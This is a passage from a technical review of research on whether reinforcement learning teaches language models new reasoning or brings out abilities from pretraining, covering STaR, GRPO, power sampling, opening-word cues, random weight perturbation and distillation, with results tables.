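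With p at 25%, a small transformer that always picked its most probable token still scored 50% after 12.8 million examples, even though it had learned the step-by-step method. When it sampled from its predictions instead, it wrote long, correct solutions about 25% of the time. Otherwise it guessed and was right half the time, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. A model minimizes its prediction loss by matching the frequencies in its data, so a method that is rare in the data is also rare in the output.

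The most probable output is correct only if long solutions make up more than a third of the data. The first running answer is the first bit. After writing it, the model either continues or stops. Long solutions, which continue, make up a proportion p of all examples. Short answers that match the first bit, which stop, make up (1 − p)/2. Continuing is therefore more probable only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

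Now suppose the model trains on its own correct answers, as in STaR. All of the long answers survive the filter, but only half of the short ones do, so the odds of a long answer double in each round. This table starts with long answers at 10%:

| Round | Odds, long to short | Long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy of the most probable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% | 55% | 50% |
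| 1 | 2 : 9 | 18% | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 : 9 | 31% | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 : 9 | 47% | 74% | 100% |
| 4 | 16 : 9 | 64% | 82% | 100% |
| 5 | 32 : 9 | 78% | 89% | 100% |

The last column jumps from chance to perfect in the third round, even though the share of long answers rises smoothly. A benchmark that recorded only the most probable output would seem to show a new ability, even though the model could already do the task one time in ten.

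The experiments followed this pattern. STaR, GRPO and a simpler policy-gradient method each took the transformer from chance to 100% accuracy after a little further training, and its answers grew from one token to 50. Long answers became more common because they were more often right, not because the reward favoured length. This may partly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew too. Reinforcement learning could fail if it began too early in pretraining, even though the answers still became longer. With only 11 or 12 bits, the transformer eventually learned the task from prediction alone.

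Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that prediction followed by STaR works, for a simpler model made of linear predictors. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every long example is correct.
- Long examples make up less than a third of the data, but their share doesn't shrink exponentially as the strings get longer.
- The reward checks every written step as well as the answer.
- Pretraining and reinforcement learning use the same task.

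Under these assumptions, the model needs few rounds. If one example in a million were long, 19 doublings would raise the share of long examples above a third, although each round would need more training.

Filtering for correct answers should favor long answers more strongly when guessing is harder. It multiplies the odds of a long answer by the success rate of long answers divided by that of short ones, and short answers to large multiplications are almost never right. Tsilivis and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers, with written working in 25% of the examples. Reinforcement learning could then raise the models' accuracy from about 0% to 100%.

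They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K's school maths problems, keeping the written reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Further supervised training improved its accuracy, but it levelled off below that of a model trained with all the reasoning. GRPO closed the gap quickly, even when it started after a single pass through the data. The model then kept improving and gave answers unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that it first relied on the few examples with reasoning and later drew on its pretraining, whose contents they didn't control.

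In the parity and multiplication experiments, the pretrained model lacked only the tendency to use what it had learned. When 75% of the parity examples showed their steps, the model quickly reached perfect accuracy through prediction alone, so a developer could have deleted most of the short answers instead of using reinforcement learning.

### Problems just beyond the training range

Producing solutions that the training data never contained is a harder test. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. For example, a zoo might have 2 elephants and 4 more lions than elephants, and the model must find the total. A program generates the calculation first and then turns it into a story, so the same calculation can also appear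 as a problem about teachers in schools. A solution counted as correct only if every step matched the true calculation, which rules out lucky guesses.

The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. After pretraining, the model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations when given 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

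On test problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On longer problems, reinforcement learning on problems with 11–14 operations consistently raised pass@128, including on problems with 15–20 operations, longer than any the model had seen in pretraining or reinforcement learning. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

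Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails with one attempt but solves when given many, then choosing new ones as it improves. These conditions would explain why Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not extend what models could do on standard maths benchmarks, which pretraining covers well, while ProRL found that it did so to some extent on less familiar tasks.

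The edge matters because GRPO learns only from problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail. The base model here could not continue past about 14 operations. It already knew each operation and had combined up to ten of them, so these results show longer reasoning rather than a new kind of reasoning.

Another experiment tested how much a model has to know about a subject before reinforcement learning can help. Pretraining included problems of every length in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every length. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model failed to carry its skills over to it. At 1% the model succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, though it had seen only the basic operations in that setting during pretraining. Pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.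 If the 1% refers to tokens, it amounts to about 100 million.

### More examples or more reward?

Supervised training on longer problems might also have produced these gains, so these experiments alone don't show that reward was necessary. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, which here meant further next-token prediction on solved problems with 11–14 operations, using the same computing budget for both. By their formula, practising one problem with reward takes as much computing as predicting about 20,000 tokens of worked solutions.

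On test problems with 11–14 operations, mid-training with little or no reinforcement learning did better than reinforcement learning with little or no mid-training. On problems with 15–20 operations, the best approach was a modest amount of mid-training followed by reinforcement learning with most of the training budget, which beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Prediction was thus the more efficient way to learn problems for which worked solutions existed, and reinforcement learning was more useful for problems beyond those.

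Pretraining and reinforcement learning don't have to be separate stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use the equivalence between filtering and policy gradients to train on text, worked solutions and a model's own correct answers with one prediction loss. They pretrained a model of 124 million parameters from scratch on data that included correct solutions to logic puzzles, then rewarded it for solving puzzles that combined the same operations in new ways. Mixing worked solutions into the end of pretraining and all of reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy and a higher pass@16 than separate stages with the same amount of compute. If that result holds for larger models, the choice and timing of training examples matter more than the stage a skill comes from.

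### Combining two functions

A person who can double a number and reverse a word doesn't need lessons in doing one after the other. It isn't obvious that the same is true of a language model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that change strings of letters. One of them, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another, func_15, puts marks around each letter:

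func_15(func_16("aabc")) = func_15("abc") = «a»«b»«c»

The function names are meaningless, so a model has to learn what each function does. The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. The model wrote worked solutions with the definitions provided, and the researchers then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. After this, it had to recall what each function does from its name.

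Next, the model practised on problems that nested one function inside another, with a reward for the correct final string. The researchers used only some of the functions for practice and tested the model on combinations of the others. The table shows test accuracy in percent for three kinds of further training:

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25 | Near 0 |
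| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as it did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

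Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of error the model made. On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's failures came from ignoring the nesting, for example by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never did this, and most of its remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single function. The skill carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills solved 17% of problems with three numbers, and 35% after practising only on nested string functions. The string practice didn't help a model without those basic skills.

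Yuan and colleagues present rejection fine-tuning as next-token prediction and conclude that reinforcement learning is a key ingredient. But rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own successful attempts, so it too is selection-based learning. The experiment finds a large difference between two ways of learning from success, but it doesn't test whether a model could learn to combine functions by imitating good examples.

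It is also unclear how much of the skill was new. Llama's earlier training data surely included code with nested function calls. Training only on problems with a single function may then have biased it toward using just one, and training with reward may have partly reversed that bias. The starting model could also solve many of the two-function problems given enough attempts, but not reliably. It had almost no ability to handle four or more functions.

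### When the model never succeeds by itself

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) made the starting point more exact. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Each test problem used two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

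Qu taught three small models both operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. Some versions then also trained on 100 or 300 worked combinations. All versions received the same reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent with one attempt, before and after it:

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 |
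| With 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 54.8 → 97.9 |
| With 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

The Qwen models had learned both operations but never solved a problem that combined them, so they never received a reward. Gemma also failed every test problem at first, even with 64 attempts at each. According to its training logs, it improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once, which gave reinforcement learning a few correct solutions to reinforce.

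The last row is the most relevant to imitation. Three hundred worked examples took Gemma from 0% to 96% before any reward, so a model can learn to combine skills by prediction alone. The same examples helped Qwen2.5 much less, and most of its improvement came from reinforcement learning. These are tiny models on a very simple task, and the right number of examples could be quite different in practice.

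Two other studies also found that reinforcement learning needs such a start. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on problems with four nested string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%, while supervised training on combinations reached about 40%, and further reinforcement learning raised this to about 50%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. If the supervised data included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each part.

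*Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model saw no worked combinations in the experiment. The tension is probably smaller than it looks, because Yuan's Llama already solved pairs of functions some of the time and so, like Gemma, could earn rewards from the start. The successful cases all began with a model that occasionally succeeded and could be rewarded for it, whether that ability came from the researchers' examples or from earlier pretraining.

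### Better steps or new ones

Practising single skills sometimes improves performance on longer problems, which seems to contradict the poor results that Yuan and colleagues had with single functions. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for one-step problems in four invented algebraic systems, including one based on a Rubik's Cube, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. The paper explains the improvement with the same arithmetic as Byrnes's 20-step example. Raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises success on a five-step problem from about 0.24% to 17%. Measured success on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

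The model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, but the paper describes it as having no capability and predicts no successes. The ability was therefore rare before training, but not absent. Training also made models worse at some individual problems while raising their average performance.

More reliable steps help only if the model can already combine them. In Wang and colleagues' problems, that probably meant working through an expression in the usual way. Yuan's model often ignored the nesting, so greater accuracy on single functions couldn't help it much. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on two separate skills, but in almost all cases they still failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning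 Post-Training* (2026) found that improvement transfers more easily from combined problems to individual skills, since practice on combined problems also improved those skills.

The way a problem's parts fit together matters as well as their number. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown solution as a tree, with smaller calculations as its branches. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers and with tree shapes they hadn't practised. But they learned balanced trees such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deep, lopsided ones, and still struggled when most of the calculation was on the right, as in 50 − (3 × (4 + 5)). This may be because a model writing from left to right has to write 50 before it has worked out what to subtract, which again requires look-ahead.

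The best candidate for a new reasoning strategy learned through reinforcement learning comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple symbol-replacement rules, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. At first, reinforcement learning made the model better at the individual rules. Later, the model began to merge several replacements into a single valid step and to make independent replacements at the same time. It reused these shortcuts on new problems, including ones that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

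Rejection fine-tuning improved the model at first but then levelled off, partly because it produced many invalid shortcuts. A filter that checks only the final answer can keep a shortcut that happened to work once. Reinforcement learning used the same kind of reward but was better at concentrating on valid shortcuts. The researchers attribute its advantage to this selectivity rather than to more exploration.

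The merged steps were not in the chains the model had learned to predict, so merging steps is closer to a new way of reasoning than producing longer or more reliable chains is. But each merged step combines several old ones, and whether the model discovered any depended on how pretraining had organised those simpler steps. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, when it simplified logic circuits. After GRPO, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before GRPO.

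## Reasoning drawn from base models without reinforcement learning

If a base model can already reason but seldom does, other methods should be able to bring the reasoning out without rewarding it. Researchers have tried changing how they sample words from the model, fixing the first words of its answer, and changing its weights at random. Their results help measure what reinforcement learning adds, because it may not have created an ability that these methods can also bring out.

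### Power sampling

A base model spreads its probability over a vast number of possible answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw from a sharper version of this distribution, in which each complete answer y has the weight

weight(y) = p(y)^α

The method sets α to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It needs no training, reference answers or checker.

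A low temperature also sharpens a model's output, but it does so one token at a time, and the result can be very different. Suppose that a model working on 3 + 4 × 5 begins with "4 × 5" 40% of the time and then always reaches 23 in the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with "3 + 4" and goes on to one of three wrong answers, each equally likely. The two methods weight a first step as follows:

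low temperature: (sum of p(y) over all answers that begin with the step)^α

power sampling: sum of p(y)^α over all answers that begin with the step

| First step | Base model | Low-temperature weight | Chance | Power-sampling weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 | 40% | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 16% | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 84% |
| 3 + 4 | 60% | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 84% | 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 | 16% |

Low temperature makes the mistake more common, while power sampling mostly avoids it. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reports that later work showed how the two differ. Power sampling weights each token as low-temperature sampling does, but also multiplies that weight by a factor for the quality of what can follow. In the example, this factor is 1 for "4 × 5" and 1/27 for "3 + 4". This is a form of look-ahead, though the sampling procedure does it and the network only supplies probabilities.

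Power sampling favours likely answers, which aren't always correct. If "3 + 4" always led to 35 in the same way, power sampling would choose that route 84% of the time. The low-temperature chess models had the same weakness when players made the same blunder.

No one can add up the weights of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model extends its answer by 192 tokens at a time. After each extension, a program picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then compares the weights of the two versions, correcting for how likely the model is to propose each one. It always accepts the new version if its corrected weight is higher, and sometimes accepts it even if it is lower. The program makes ten of these attempts per extension, so the model generates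 about nine times as many tokens as usual. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), starts the rewriting where the model was most uncertain about the next token, since those are probably the points where the answer could have gone in a different direction.

The table gives accuracy in percent with one final answer per problem. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. Karan and Du trained the GRPO models on mathematics only.

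| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86% of GRPO's gain. However, lowering the temperature alone recovered 54–67%, so much of power sampling's improvement came from avoiding unlikely tokens. Its dramatic lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on HumanEval is the least informative result, because it came from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which isn't a base model, and because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

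Power sampling preserved more of the base model's variety than GRPO did. With many attempts per problem, it solved about as many MATH500 problems as the base model, while the GRPO model solved fewer.

*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of searching a base model's output. Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning got the same number of attempts at MATH500 and used the same sampling method. With up to four attempts, the base model did not match the trained model under any of 24 methods, but with 16 attempts it did under 13 of them. When the base model could use more elaborate searches, its best results reached the trained model's score at every number of attempts. Picking the best search after seeing the results overstates the base model's performance, so Sun and colleagues also fitted a simple rule for how many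 attempts the base model needs. The rule's predictions were off by 3.4 points on average. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly made good answers easier to sample, at least under the training recipe they tested.

### Two tokens at the start of an answer

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) changed only the first two tokens of each answer. They worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also publishes its training data. The first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised the base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%. A version that Ai2 had trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model scored 75%.

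The search for an opening did not use the problems' correct answers. It took the 20 openings the model was most likely to write, had the model answer 30 training problems 16 times with each, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. For Qwen3-14B this was "Alright,", which raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72% to 87%, level with the version trained with reinforcement learning.

The cue seems to do more than make answers longer, although Olmo's average answer did grow from 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Some other openings led to answers about twice as long as the cue's but scored worse than no cue. The cue also kept its advantage when the researchers cut all answers off at the same length.

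Reinforcement learning favoured the same openings. In the researchers' own runs of 300 GRPO steps on a mathematics dataset, the probability that a model would begin with its cue rose from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen. When the base Olmo continued from an opening written by its trained version, it was about as accurate as the trained version. Reinforcement learning brought little further improvement when the cue was fixed from the start. Most of the gain in these runs seems to have come from learning how to begin.

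### Where "Okay" got its effect

The Olmo result is weaker evidence that prediction alone teaches reasoning than it first appears, because the model had already been trained on examples of reasoning. After pretraining on web text and other documents, Olmo went through mid-training on a smaller, curated mix that included long reasoning traces written by other models. "Okay" is the first word of 83% of those traces.

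Wang and colleagues tested whether "okay" got its effect from the mid-training data. They replaced it with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mix and repeated the mid-training from the same starting point. When they began each model's answers with "Chicken", the new model scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mix. After a similar edit, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step".

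The original cue still worked after the edit. When given "Okay" as its opening, the edited model scored 38.3%, although it would almost never have written that opening itself. The cue had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model must have learned some of the association from earlier text.

The edit changed the label on the traces but not the reasoning in them. It therefore shows that a cue can get its effect from the texts in which it appears, but not that Olmo learned to reason from those texts. Two other observations make it more likely that Olmo did. After "Okay", the model's activations became more similar to those produced by the reasoning traces, and 97% of its answers contained phrases about checking the work. After the opening "To", only 5% contained such phrases, and the activations moved towards those for ordinary mathematical explanations.

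Ai2's report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists where the traces came from. About 8.3% of the 100-billion-token mix is text labelled as "thinking", including traces from QwQ, Gemini and Llama Nemotron, and a public collection of traces named OpenThoughts2. Another 7.4% consists of mathematical web pages that Ai2 had Qwen3 rewrite. Ai2 added the traces to prepare the model for later training, including the experiments that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

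Alibaba's Qwen team trained QwQ, one of these sources, with reinforcement learning, and most of the others were probably trained that way too. Olmo's base model was therefore trained partly by distillation before any reinforcement learning of its own. This is inherited selection, even though every stage of the base model's training used the ordinary prediction loss. The 78% shows that Olmo needed little or no reward of its own to do well on MATH500, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on human text would have done as well.

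The term "base model" hides this difference. Comparing such a model with a version further trained by reinforcement learning measures what a second round of selection adds to the first. The second round may look unimportant because the first had already produced much of the improvement.

### Harder problems

MATH500 is also fairly easy for current models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling and opening words on 120 problems from the AIME competition. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, then measured how much of that gain each method could recover in the base model.

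Power sampling did not consistently improve accuracy. It scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, about the same as always choosing the most probable token, and 9.6% on the 2024 problems, which was worse than that method. It raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, still well below the GRPO model's 84.4%.

These results conflict less with Karan and Du's than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the output somewhat. On MATH500 they found gains of 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, while Karan and Du's gains over low-temperature sampling were 3 to 8 points. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text may produce more of it, and long answers provide more opportunities for repetition.

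Starting the answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. That recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning, far less than Wang and colleagues found on MATH500. The next table compares their results, with accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of the reinforcement learning gain that the cue recovered.

| Model and problems | Base | With cue | After reinforcement learning | Share recovered |
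|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 99 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 121 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 19.3 | 35 |

For Olmo, the cue recovers all of the gain from reinforcement learning on the easier problems and about half on the harder ones. Qwen3-14B doesn't fit that pattern, perhaps because its reinforcement learning used the MATH training set, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their model on a different set of competition problems. A cue can more easily recover a large share of a small gain than of a large one, so the figures in the last column depend on the strength of the reinforcement learning as well as that of the cue.

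### Borrowing one choice in 25

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models together, giving both the same text at each position. If the models agreed on the most probable next token, the base model sampled as usual. If they disagreed, the trained model's choice was used instead. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%).

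Reinforcement learning may have taught the model more than the small share of tokens it supplied would suggest. The base model wrote 96% of each answer, but each token taken from the trained model became part of the text that the base model continued, so it could change everything after it. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the base model's usual length and close to the trained model's. About 250 of those tokens came from the trained model.

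The number of tokens changed doesn't measure how hard it was to learn which tokens to change. In the path-star task with two arms of 40 nodes, for example, a model that has learned only the edge lookup succeeds half the time. Taking just the first node, about 2.5% of the answer, from a model that can plan would raise its success rate to 100%. Choosing that node is the only step that requires planning, which the first model can't do at all.

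Two further tests suggest that the trained model's token choices matter. Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening and used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy was 14.7%, so committing to a choice instead of sampling explains only a small part of the benefit. They also tried rules that insert the trained model's characteristic words. Forcing "Wait" at points where the models tended to disagree lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model writes "Wait" between five and six times per answer, but when a looser rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

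The trained model has therefore learned when a check is worth making, along with much that is less visible. The researchers examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. In these answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and under 3% were openings or signs of reflection such as "Wait".

Whether the ability is new depends, as in the 20-step example, on how likely the base model was to make each decisive choice by itself. None of this evidence settles the question, and the 4% figure shows only how often the two models' first choices differed.

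Repeated sampling suggests that training mostly made this model more reliable at making choices it could already make. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues found with other models. The combination solved 67.5%, reliably more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Borrowing a few of the trained model's decisions seems to keep much of the variety that reinforcement learning usually removes. This method can't replace reinforcement learning, because the trained model has to run at every step.

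### Random changes to the weights

Reinforcement learning combines selection with a gradient that adjusts the weights step by step. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, removed the gradient. Their method, RandOpt, has three steps:

1. It makes thousands of copies of a model, typically 5,000, and adds small random numbers to the weights of each.
2. It scores every copy on a small set of training problems and keeps the best 50.
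3. For each new problem, the 50 copies answer and the most common answer wins.

This is a very simple form of selection-based learning, with whole models as the candidates rather than answers, and only one round of scoring. Choosing one copy out of 5,000 can provide at most about 12 bits of information about the task, and choosing a set of 50 at most about 400. If such a selection improves a model's reasoning, nearly everything the reasoning requires must already have been in the weights.

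*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compares RandOpt with GRPO on several tasks. The table shows percent accuracy on Countdown.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| GRPO, one answer | 32.6 | 68.5 |
| RandOpt, best copy only | 10.4 | 74.4 |
| RandOpt, vote among 50 copies | 58.4 | 85.0 |

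For Qwen, the best single copy was hardly better than the starting model, so the improvement depended on the vote. Voting also helps models trained with reinforcement learning. The GRPO version of Olmo reached about 79% when Gan and Isola took a vote over 50 of its answers, eliminating most of RandOpt's lead. Voting also works only for tasks with a short final answer that can match across copies.

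Better formatting explains part of the gain. Gan and Isola broke down the results of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, using a strict checker that rejects correct answers in the wrong format. RandOpt gained 19.0 points from questions where the starting model had the right answer in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had answered incorrectly. GRPO's gain also came from both. The 12.3 points are a real improvement in correctness, but they are well under half of the headline gain.

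RandOpt barely improved untrained networks or GPT-2, but began to work well at around 1.5 billion parameters. Gan and Isola's explanation is that many small changes to a large pretrained model's weights make it better at some task, usually while making it worse at others, whereas in a small or untrained model such changes are too rare to find by guessing. They call this abundance of useful changes a thicket. The gains levelled off as they tried more copies and larger models. They leave open whether random changes could teach a model a skill far beyond its starting ability.

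Most of the models tested with RandOpt had gone through instruction tuning, which may have included earlier training with rewards. RandOpt improved the base version of Olmo-3-7B, but that model had already learned from reasoning traces. The results are therefore good evidence that very crude selection is enough after the right training, but much weaker evidence about whether human text alone can provide that training.

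### Base models from before reasoning models

The cleanest evidence for prediction alone would come from models whose training text contains no output from reasoning models. Older models meet this condition because they predate reasoning models. Researchers cited by Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that language models wrote out intermediate reasoning when the prompt included a few worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. GPT-J, a model of the same generation, succeeded rarely, but often enough for STaR to build on. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that traced models' mathematical reasoning to pretraining documents that show relevant solution methods. Short chains of reasoning therefore don't depend on imitating a reasoning model.

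Long, self-correcting answers are harder to find in older models. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, two months before OpenAI's o1-preview. With a plain prompt, 94% of its responses contained no answer that a program could extract. It solved 18% of MATH500 when given four worked examples, but every opening cue that Wang and colleagues tried lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, released in September 2024, scored 63% without a cue, and opening with "Okay" lowered that by three points.

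One would expect this if "Okay" and "Alright" work because later models were trained on thousands of traces that begin with them. But the evidence comes from only a handful of models, and Llama's failure may have more to do with its weak mathematics and formatting. The results also don't show that the older models couldn't reflect. The base model Qwen2.5-7B, also from September 2024, identified a contradiction and started again in the problem about the town's residents. Few long reasoning traces were public by then, so this may be the best example of reflection learned without them. However, Qwen's unpublished pretraining data could still include solutions written by its developers' earlier models.

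Because Olmo's data are public, researchers can test where this behaviour comes from. The cue already helped Olmo before mid-training, which hints that ordinary pretraining text teaches some of the behaviour, although recent web pages can also contain chatbots' answers. Researchers could replace the thinking text (8.3% of the mid-training data) and the pages that Qwen3 rewrote with worked solutions by people, repeat the mid-training, and search again for an opening that makes the model deliberate. This would remove the thinking traces entirely, whereas the "chicken" experiment changed one word in them.

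## Small models that learn to reason by copying larger ones

Olmo's mid-training mixed reasoning traces into a much larger body of other text. Distillation usually trains a model directly on such traces. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used in that year's frontier models.

### One 32B model, rewarded or distilled

*DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. Another was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples from R1's development, without reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

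| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation also worked on much smaller models. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Early in the project, DeepSeek's researchers had tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The models' answers became longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully.

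Small models can sometimes learn from reward, though. In a later run, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so it probably hadn't learned from any reasoning model's traces.

The 32B comparison does not count the compute used to train the teacher. R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the student and was trained with reinforcement learning. So the experiment mostly shows that copying what a large model found through exploration works better than having a small model explore. The researchers conclude that distillation is economical, but going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

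In experiments by Yue and colleagues, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 could solve a wider range of problems than the original model, even when both had many attempts. Reinforcement learning had not produced this result. They conclude that the student had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. But pass@k has the same weakness here as before, because carrying out each step more reliably can also make long problems solvable.

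### A thousand examples or fewer

Two projects from early 2025 asked how few traces a student needs. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed faulty examples and then questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, leaving 24,496. To get a varied set, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. The final 1,000 examples covered 50 subjects, and training on them took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

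Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed. Their candidate solutions came from people and several models, including R1. They discarded those with wrong answers, then chose the ones that explained the difficult steps fully and included frequent checks.

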